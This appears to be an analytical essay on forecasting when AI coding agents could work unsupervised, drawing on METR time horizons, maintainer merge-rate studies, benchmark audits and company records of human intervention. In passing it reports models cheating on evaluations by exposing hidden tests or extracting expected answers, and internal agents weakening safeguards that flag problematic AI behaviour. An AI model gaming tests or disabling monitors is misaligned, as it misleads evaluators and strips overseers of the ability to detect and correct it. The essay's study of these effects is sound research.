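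Even if METR is right, the 99% horizon will not catch up with the 50% horizon if both grow at the same rate. The 99% horizon would have to double 8.1 times from GPT-5's level to reach 137 minutes. That would take 29 months at 3.6 months per doubling, 35 months at 4.3 and about four and a half years at 6.5. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the 99% horizon would reach that length around the start of 2028, the summer of 2028 or the end of 2029.

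Some firms don't need a 99% success rate. Automated tests catch some failures before anyone merges the code, and a mistake in an internal tool may cost less than the time spent looking for it. A forecaster should first decide what failure rate the firm would tolerate after such checks, then find the matching log-odds. Success rates of 95% and 99% are 2.9 doublings apart on GPT-5's curve, which is more than a year at 4.3 months per doubling.

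### How closely the tasks resemble real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program checks the results. Real projects are usually messier. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

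METR therefore accepts that horizons are shorter on real work but sees little evidence that they grow more slowly. This distinction matters a great deal to a forecast. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours on METR's tasks but only 1.6 hours on a firm's own. If both double every 4.3 months, the firm's horizon will stay about 14 months behind and reach 160 hours in about 29 months. If the firm's horizon doubles only every 6.5 months, reaching 160 hours will take about 43 months, and the lag will keep growing.

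There is now stronger evidence that the lag is large. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's graph are more than 30 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work.

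Real work may also have a slower trend, but this is less certain. The messiness test covered only tasks that a program could score, and only models up to early 2025. Epoch AI has since found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. A forecaster who uses a doubling time of 3.6 months for checkable coding tasks should probably use a longer one for work that includes deciding what to build.

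A separate problem with the human timings is that the people METR timed had never seen the code before. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of METR's own pull requests, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the problems. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. A 16-hour horizon may therefore correspond to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours of work for someone who knows the project.

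METR agrees and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 is 4.2, so at 4.3 months per doubling, the correction adds 10 to 18 months to the forecast for when an agent could do what an experienced employee does in a week. The range comes from only a few pull requests in one organisation, and the gap would be smaller in a simple codebase that newcomers learn quickly. Adding this delay to the lag from messiness would count some of it twice, since unfamiliar code is part of what makes real work messy for an agent.

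### Few long tasks and frequent cheating

The horizons of the newest models depend on the longest tasks, for which METR has the least data. In the January 2026 suite, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of those. The latest models were already succeeding at most of them. When an agent can complete nearly every task, a few failures determine where the curve crosses 50%, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

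The November suite has longer tasks, which make the graph usable again above 16 hours, but the scale is less certain because most of the human completion times are estimates. A person guessing the length of a 100-hour task may be off by a factor of two. If guesses are consistently too high for long tasks, horizons will appear to grow faster than they do.

The timings METR did collect may be biased in the opposite direction. On the tasks longer than a minute in the original suite, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and METR counted only the successes. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures would raise AI horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring a forecast date forward by about two months. That analysis couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the harder tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be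 wrong.

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people can greatly affect the slope. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench problems with estimated completion times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the estimates were too low for how long the easier problems take people unfamiliar with the code.

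Cheating has become another serious source of uncertainty. METR counts an agent as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some submissions, the model included code that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

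The horizon depends on what happens to those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest and lowest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it is not a neutral compromise.

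Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a forecast of unsupervised development. Human reviewers are supposed to catch changes that pass tests by exploiting them, and such changes would do harm if they reached users unreviewed. However, the rule can understate ability, because an agent fails if it cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. A later model that cheated less could gain a much longer horizon without being better at programming, which would look like a sudden jump in ability to anyone fitting the trend.

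METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That was a sensible judgment about one model, but a measurement interpreted using the trend can't also be evidence that the trend continued. A forecaster could fit the trend line with and without the model's 11.3-hour figure, and treat any difference between the two forecast dates as part of the uncertainty.

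## Extrapolating the quality of AI-written code

Time horizons are mostly measured by whether results pass automated checks. Maintainers of a codebase may have to read and alter its code for years, so they reject some changes that work. A forecast of when human review will end therefore also needs a trend in the merge rate, the share of proposed changes that maintainers would accept. The most careful study of merge rates covers only five models, the newest from September 2025.

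### Code that works but isn't fit to merge

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a small task in a C++ project. The project printed warnings from many places in its code, and the task was to send them all through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. Under the task's grading rules, this flaw is enough to reject the model's code.

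Maintainers also look at whether a change touches unrelated files, follows the project's conventions and comes with useful tests. FrontierCode, the benchmark Lu and colleagues built at the software company Cognition, checks the tests by running them on the original, faulty code. Tests that pass on that code can't detect the fault.

Some qualities of code are hard to test automatically. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives the example of documentation, which is ordinary prose. Since reinforcement learning relies largely on automatic checks, models may improve faster at what those checks cover than at the other things maintainers care about.

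### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR published a direct comparison of test scores and merge decisions. METR asked four active maintainers whether they would merge five models' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The models ranged from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic made all of them except GPT-5.

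The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, without being told who had written each change. METR concedes that they may sometimes have guessed, either from an AI model's style or because they remembered a change their project had merged. They had no automated checks to run, though they knew the changes had passed tests. They were also asked to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the agents' changes to be approved.

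Human reviewers disagree with one another, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions. Their projects had already merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. On average they rated the human solutions about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over final details. METR uses the 68% as its baseline, so a model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

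On the adjusted scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Chance alone seldom produces a result more than two standard errors from zero.) Merge rates also rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores did, with a standard error of 5.5. METR published these gaps with and without the adjustment, and the two versions together imply that test scores averaged about 58% and rose by 28 points a year, while merge rates averaged about 33% of the baseline and rose by 18 points a year.

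The reasons for rejection also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher merge rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on that merge rate, but it produced working solutions with poor code quality for many of the problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was well behind that of the Anthropic models.

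### A solid gap in level and a weak gap in trend

METR repeated the comparison in several ways. The table gives each gap in points, with its standard error in brackets. A positive number means the merge rate was lower, or improved more slowly, than the test scores.

| Analysis | Gap in level | Gap in yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five, without the human baseline | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
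| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in level is about four standard errors or more in every row. It remains under a more lenient rule that counts a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. SWE-bench Verified scores overstate the share of these models' changes that a project would accept.

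The gap in trend is much less reliable. Restricting the analysis to models that led the field at their release removes GPT-5, which alone cuts the gap from 9.6 points a year to 4.1, with a standard error three times as large as the estimate. In scikit-learn, merge decisions instead improved faster than test scores, although chance could explain that too.

The estimate of the level is more reliable than the estimate of the trend because every reviewed change adds information about the level, while the trend depends on how quality varies with the release dates of only five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a large influence on the slope because it came out eight months before the next of the five. The standard errors also treat the choice of models as fixed, so they understate how much a different five might have changed the result.

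They also leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap in level would run from about 16 to 30 points, and the gap in trend from about 5 to 13 points a year. A forecaster should correct for the gap in level and treat the gap in trend as a possibility.

### Did merge rates rise at all?

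The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* examines whether the merge rates in the study trend upward. It compares three curves by fitting each to four of the five models and using it to predict the merge rate of the model left out, repeating this for every model. The Brier score is the average squared error of those predictions, so lower is better. Its square root gives a typical error in percentage points.

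| Curve | Brier score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line sloping upward | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step up, then level | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Flat throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The post concludes that language models have not become better at programming for over a year, but this goes well beyond the evidence. The best and worst curves differ by only 1.4 points in their typical error. The best curve also omits the step up in late 2024, which the post itself points out and METR's comparison of the two oldest models supports. Since that step is the clearest change in the data, a test that ranks this curve first probably can't tell the curves apart.

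Leaving out one model at a time also puts straight lines at a disadvantage, because a line has to extrapolate when the missing model is the first or last. With five evenly spaced models, a line's error on an end point grows to 2.5 times what it was when the line was fitted to all five, compared with 1.25 times for a flat curve.

Chance could also hide a sizeable improvement. With 95 problems per model, two models' merge rates would have to differ by about 17 points on the adjusted scale for chance to be an unlikely explanation (somewhat less after accounting for the models attempting the same problems). The flat part of the stepped curve covers about seven months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If merge rates were rising by 18 points a year, they would have risen by 11 points in that time, too little to distinguish reliably from chance.

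Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised other objections to *Are LLMs not getting better?* One pointed out that the study mixes Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models with its more expensive Opus line, and omits Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a noticeable improvement. Another thought that the underlying models improve in jumps, perhaps once a year, while the software around them improves steadily. A third called "mergeable" vague, because someone may accept all AI-written code on a one-person project but expect a large professional project to reject most of it.

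The missing models are a good reason not to extend the flat curve to late 2026, but they aren't evidence that merge rates rose during 2025. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that a jump may have followed, but says that people also claimed jumps throughout 2025.

### From a merge rate to a date

The choice of curve greatly affects the forecast. The flat and stepped curves never reach the human baseline, because neither rises any further. The straight line implied by METR's figures was at about 42% of the baseline when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. If it continued, it would reach 100% in late 2028.

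For a straight line, the wait is the remaining distance divided by the yearly gain. A model at half the human baseline has 50 points to go:

| Gain per year | Time to reach the human baseline |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 years |
| 20 points | 2.5 years |
| 30 points | 1.7 years |

The last two rates are close to the study's trends for merge decisions (18 points a year) and test scores (28 points a year), so using the test-score trend would make the forecast date about ten months too early. Starting from the test score instead of the merge rate would cause a larger error, because gaining 24 points at 20 points a year takes more than 14 months.

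Suppose instead that progress comes in jumps of 20 points, one at the end of each year. The model goes from 50% to 70%, then 90%, and passes the baseline after three years, only six months later than it would with steady progress at the same average pace. But a forecaster who looked at the data just before the first jump would see a flat line and might predict that the model would never pass the baseline.

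A straight-line forecast is unreliable near the ceiling because it eventually predicts a merge rate above 100%. Suppose a model takes 2.5 years to go from an actual acceptance rate of 34%, which is half the baseline, to 68%. A straight line then reaches 95% two years later and 100% about four months after that. If progress is instead steady in log-odds, going from 68% to 95% takes 3.9 years, and the rate never reaches 100%. The two methods agree about the middle of the range but differ by almost two years on when the rate reaches 95%, a level of reliability a firm might want before it stopped reading code.

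The merge rate may also have a ceiling well below 95%. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, so near that ceiling the merge rate partly measures how much reviewers disagree. Firms also review human code, so an agent that matched the human baseline wouldn't necessarily be exempt from review.

### What the study leaves out

The agents had one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their code after getting comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. If maintainers accepted a third of an agent's changes at first, and half of the rest after one round of comments, the merge rate would double to two thirds.

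A maintainer's comments are a form of supervision, though, so a forecast of unsupervised development should start from the first-attempt rate unless another agent can supply comments of similar quality. The study didn't test whether one can.

The newest model in the study is now 14 months old, and the tasks required only small code changes. The human solutions in the sample altered about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in METR's earlier study, which covered one model and 18 tasks. Estimates of how long a task these models can handle also depend on whether tests or maintainers are used to evaluate the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on the SWE-bench problems was about 50 minutes based on tests and eight minutes based on maintainers' judgments, though the problems vary too little in length for either figure to be precise.

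Maintainers' standards may change too. If maintainers care less about style as agents write more of the code, merge rates will rise without any improvement in the models. If overworked maintainers become stricter, merge rates could fall while the models improve.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The study's benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has its own faults. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keep 500.

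For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining faulty problems had miscellaneous faults.

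The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and perhaps less, since the 362 problems the audit didn't examine may also include faulty ones. The best published score had risen 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. At the 28 points a year implied by METR's sample, it would have risen 14 points.

Some of the remaining progress may have come from memory. The problems come from public projects, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human solution or exact details of the description for at least some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning cited the release notes of a later version of the software, which named the parameter that the hidden tests required. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than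 the whole six-month gain in the best score. A trend this close to the maximum score could therefore come entirely from something other than programming skill, though this doesn't prove that memory caused the gain.

These faults affect METR's results less than they might seem to. Memorizing the human solution should inflate a model's scores from both the tests and the maintainers. Tests that reject good code are a greater concern, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. METR checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. With so few problems, the true share could be as high as 19%, but correcting for the observed rate hardly changed the results.

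The scores also depend on the software that runs the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and warns of a major upgrade to Epoch's test setup in February 2026. In a trend line that crosses that date, gains from the upgrade could look like gains from better models.

### Newer models on stricter benchmarks

FrontierCode covers models that METR's study could not. More than 20 maintainers wrote its tasks and grading rules. Some rules are blockers, and a solution that breaks one scores zero. A solution that breaks none is scored by the weighted share of all the quality criteria it meets, so one that a maintainer would merge can still score below 100%. A FrontierCode score is therefore not a merge rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page notes that Cognition reports the plain pass rate separately.

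In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's main set of 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. These scores are 20 and 11 points higher than the June score on the main set, but the differences don't measure progress because the benchmark had changed. Version 1.1 gives zero to agents that look up the solution online, and version 2.0 has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers.

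Scores on a single version are safer to compare. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports version 1.1 scores of 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53.3% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. It also reports 42.0% and 50.0% for two generations of Cognition's own model. But the score fell slightly from Grok 4.6 (48.0%) to Grok 4.7 (47.6%). Most newer models scored higher than their predecessors, but the gains varied too much to support a precise yearly rate.

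The stricter version also changed the order:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

SWE-2, which Cognition trained, fell from third place to sixth among the eight models listed. One difference is that version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that the bug in the request also exists in a neighbouring piece of code. People who delegate work often don't ask for this explicitly. At 20 points a year, SWE-2's 26-point drop would take almost 16 months to make up, so the choice of standard can shift a forecast date by more than a year.

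Models with equal scores may also be good at different things. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each produced a "tasteful" solution to 33 of its tasks. All three did so on only 13 tasks, and at least one did so on 55. A firm that could tell which model's answer to trust would get far more acceptable code than any one model's trend line suggests, but today a human reviewer often makes that judgment.

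### Defects and security after the merge

If nobody reviews a change, its faults will surface only later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 agent pull requests after they were merged and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that wrote the original change also supplied 69.6% of the fixes. When they were merged, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others, which is discouraging for any plan to have people read only the risky ones. The clearest warning sign was the number of separate commits, or saved steps, in the change.

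Differences between agents make trends in their combined results harder to interpret. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that on several measures of quality and maintenance they differed more from one another than from people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that, after statistical adjustment, projects merge 84.3% of Claude's pull requests and 43% of Devin's. If developers switched from Devin to Claude, the combined merge rate could therefore rise without either agent improving, just as it can when agents take on easier tasks.

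Both agents' merge rates are far above the roughly 23% that METR's maintainers accepted before adjustment. The settings are very different, since project owners choose which tasks to delegate, can ask for revisions, and sometimes merge without reading. The two kinds of merge rate are therefore not comparable enough to plot on one graph.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that conclusions about how long code survives after a merge depend on how researchers measure survival. A line may disappear, for instance, because it was faulty or because the project dropped the feature it belonged to.

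Evidence on security is even harder to turn into a trend. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies of AI-assisted programming. It cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications that people had built largely by describing them to an AI system. A single audit can't show whether that rate is rising or falling. The review also found that studies differ in their terms, their assumptions about attackers and their methods, so a fall in reported flaws from one study to the next might only mean that the later study used an easier test.

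Most of this research compares agents with people or with one another, but forecasting requires repeating the same measurement on successive generations of models. The odds that code is later fixed would be a good first measure to repeat. If a 2027 study used the same projects and waiting period and found an odds ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.62, agents' code would have become more dependable relative to people's, regardless of any change in reviewers' preferences.

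## Measuring how often people still step in at AI companies

Time horizons and merge rates come from tasks that researchers picked for a test. AI companies keep records of the tasks their own staff give to agents, including whether anyone had to step in. These records are the most direct evidence on interventions, because forecasters don't have to guess how test scores translate to everyday work. But they are harder to interpret in other ways, because staff choose which tasks to delegate and companies choose which results to publish.

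### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI published detailed figures in September and November 2026. They cover its research organisation, which includes people who build research infrastructure or manage projects.

For the September post, an AI agent examined researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any graph point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people stepped in at least once during over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so many of those successes were joint efforts.

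In November OpenAI reported how often agents finished without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so a forecaster shouldn't join these figures to the September curves.

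A researcher who gives an agent a three-hour task still has to step in, or gets a failed result, slightly more than half the time. Larger projects contain several such tasks. If failures were independent, an agent would complete three in a row unaided about 10% of the time (0.46³).

The unassisted success rate also understates what agents can do. If a researcher redirects an agent to save time, the task no longer counts as unassisted, even if the agent would have recovered by itself. Suppose people still stepped in during half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Agents finished 35% of all tasks of that length alone, which would make the total success rate 70%. The two posts use different methods, so 70% is only an illustration. But a company could be getting good results from most of its long tasks while people still stepped in on most of them.

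Success varied even more between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes, between 1 August and 18 October OpenAI's agents finished unaided an estimated 79% of their training-run monitoring tasks but only 25% of their tasks on inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The gap is 2.42 in log-odds. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 0.15 log-odds a month, and at that pace serving code would need 16 months to reach the level monitoring has already reached. Some of the gap may come from differences in task length.

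Work on serving code is also much more like ordinary software development. An agent that watches a training run for problems may not change any code. An average over all research tasks could therefore make unsupervised development look closer than it is.

The records contain little about deciding what to build, because high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. They contain more about troubleshooting, where agents seem to have replaced help that colleagues used to give one another. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

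A lower intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean less total supervision. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October, compared with 3.1 for every workday of human labour in mid-August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). If the number of tasks grew in proportion, by 84%, while the share needing help fell by a quarter, people would have stepped in on 38% more tasks.

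### What Google and Anthropic counted

About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to guide the AI or do some of the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure counts large and small changes equally. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that parts of the company's AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved", and that the process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

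The other 12% of changes needed no steering or contribution, but someone may still have reviewed them, just as Google's engineers approve the AI-generated code in its 75% figure. So at most about 12% of all the changes count as unsupervised, and the share could be close to zero.

Google's 12% and OpenAI's percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Google's agents are far worse. Google's figure is a share of all changes, including any that people wrote themselves, while OpenAI's are shares of the tasks that people gave to agents. If people wrote a quarter of Google's changes themselves, agents would have handled 12 of every 75 remaining changes alone, or 16%. Large and small changes also count equally in Google's figure, while OpenAI's figures are for tasks of a given length.

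A measure of interventions can count a run as fully autonomous even when people reject most of what it proposes. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes such a run at Google. Engineers left the model alone for 11 hours to find and fix causes of slowness in the company's software for building agents, which has nearly 17,000 automated tests. They shipped two of the resulting optimizations, one of which cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40%, and rejected four in review.

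Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 task types at its most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

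Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI adds that the index weights tasks by human working time. Each company has therefore measured something different:

| Company | Share of what? | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents | The agent succeeds with no intervention | 46% in October 2026 |
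| Google DeepMind | Code changes | No person steers or contributes | About 12%, reported in October 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI research and development, weighted by working time | Claude does most of the task while a person supervises | 26% in August 2026 |

Anthropic's figure rose very quickly, but part of the speed probably comes from how the scale divides work into levels. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher. If many types of task are just below the line between collaborating and leading, a small improvement in Claude can move many of them across it at once. The same could happen at the line between leading and full autonomy, so a forecaster shouldn't take the present 0% as evidence that AL5 is far away. They also shouldn't extrapolate the rise to 26% as though it measured the end of supervision.

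Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company oversees what agents do on its systems. One monitor checks actions before agents take them. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person.

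These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so their figures are a poor measure of how often engineers correct ordinary code. A low number of blocks could also mean that a monitor is missing dangerous behaviour. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. If agents weakened a monitor whose blocks a forecaster was counting, the count would fall and supervision would seem less necessary even though the need for it had grown.

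### From 46% to 99%

OpenAI's figures are the best suited to extrapolation because they measure unassisted success at two dates. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 points in the seven months from March to October, or 3.3 points a month. At that pace, gaining the 53 more points needed to reach 99% would take another 16 months, until February 2028.

If the log-odds of success rise steadily, reaching a 99% success rate would take twice as long. The log-odds rose from −1.21 to −0.16 in October, or 0.15 a month. A 99% success rate has log-odds of 4.60, which is 4.76 higher, so reaching it at that pace would take 32 months, until June 2029.

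The choice of curve hardly matters at first:

| Unassisted success rate | Wait on a straight line | Wait with steady log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 13 months | 16 months |
| 95% | 15 months | 21 months |
| 99% | 16 months | 32 months |
| 99.9% | 16 months | 47 months |

The two curves stay within about two percentage points of each other until August 2027. New data could fit both almost perfectly for most of a year and still leave a forecaster unsure whether 99% was six or 22 months away.

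The two lines separate near the top because a straight line implies that every percentage point is equally easy to gain. Going from 46% to 56% means eliminating 10 of every 54 failures, while going from 89% to 99% means eliminating 10 of every 11, but on the straight line both take three months. On the log-odds line, the failure rate near the top halves about every 4.6 months, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 15 months. The log-odds line is usually a better default, since the remaining failures are likely to be the ones that earlier improvements couldn't fix.

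The log-odds of success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose by 0.18 a month, slightly more than on shorter ones. If both trends continued, agents would become more reliable on the longer tasks in about 14 months, when both success rates would be around 87%, and would reach 99% on them first. That is hard to believe unless people delegate much easier work in the longer group. More likely, at least one of the trends will change. Two dates aren't enough to show which, and a forecaster estimating when agents will reach 99% should allow for an error of a year or more in either direction.

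### How the records can mislead

The most serious problem is that people change what they delegate as they learn to trust agents. OpenAI cautions that this may account for some of the improvement. The effect can go either way. Suppose that in March researchers delegated 65 routine tasks for every 35 hard ones, and that agents succeeded on 30% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones. The overall rate would be 23%, as OpenAI found. Either of these changes would then produce October's 46%:

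- **Researchers got better at choosing suitable tasks.** They now delegate 80 routine tasks for every 20 hard ones, and agents succeed on 50% and 30%. On March's mix of tasks the rate would have been 43%.
- **Researchers became more ambitious.** They now delegate 40 routine tasks for every 60 hard ones, and agents succeed on 70% and 30%. On March's mix the rate would have been 56%.

Agents improved by 20 points in one case and 33 in the other, but the published figure was the same in both. The September post offers some evidence of growing ambition, since it reports that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of that effect, because one three-hour task can be much vaguer than another.

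A company could fix the problem by reporting success on the same mix of tasks every month. Without that, a forecaster can test how much changes in the mix affect the forecast. If only half of the 23-point rise came from better agents, and the mix stays the same from now on, the log-odds line reaches 99% in 59 months instead of 32.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, could make agents look better than they are. Suppose a classifier can't judge 30 of 100 tasks and finds that agents succeeded on 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks. The true success rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. The lower half of that range is more likely, because tasks with a clear outcome tend to be those a program can check, and agents do best on those.

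Task lengths are estimates too. If OpenAI's estimates were twice as long as people would really need, the 46% would apply to tasks that take one to two hours, and the 35% now listed for the longer group would apply to tasks that take two to four. Epoch AI had a similar problem when it used AI judges to estimate how long changes to OpenAI's public Codex code would take an experienced engineer without AI. The estimate for a single day's work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats such estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

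Some delegated tasks are also impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't produce, or forget to give the agent access to a file it needs. As with faulty test tasks, even a few of these would make 99% unreachable.

Finally, companies decide what outsiders see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Such secrecy may hide companies' most impressive results, but companies also have a marketing reason to publish them, so it isn't clear whether the public record overstates or understates their progress. Companies also choose when to publish. OpenAI gave no date for its next update, and a company that publishes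 only after good months will show a steeper trend than it really has.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

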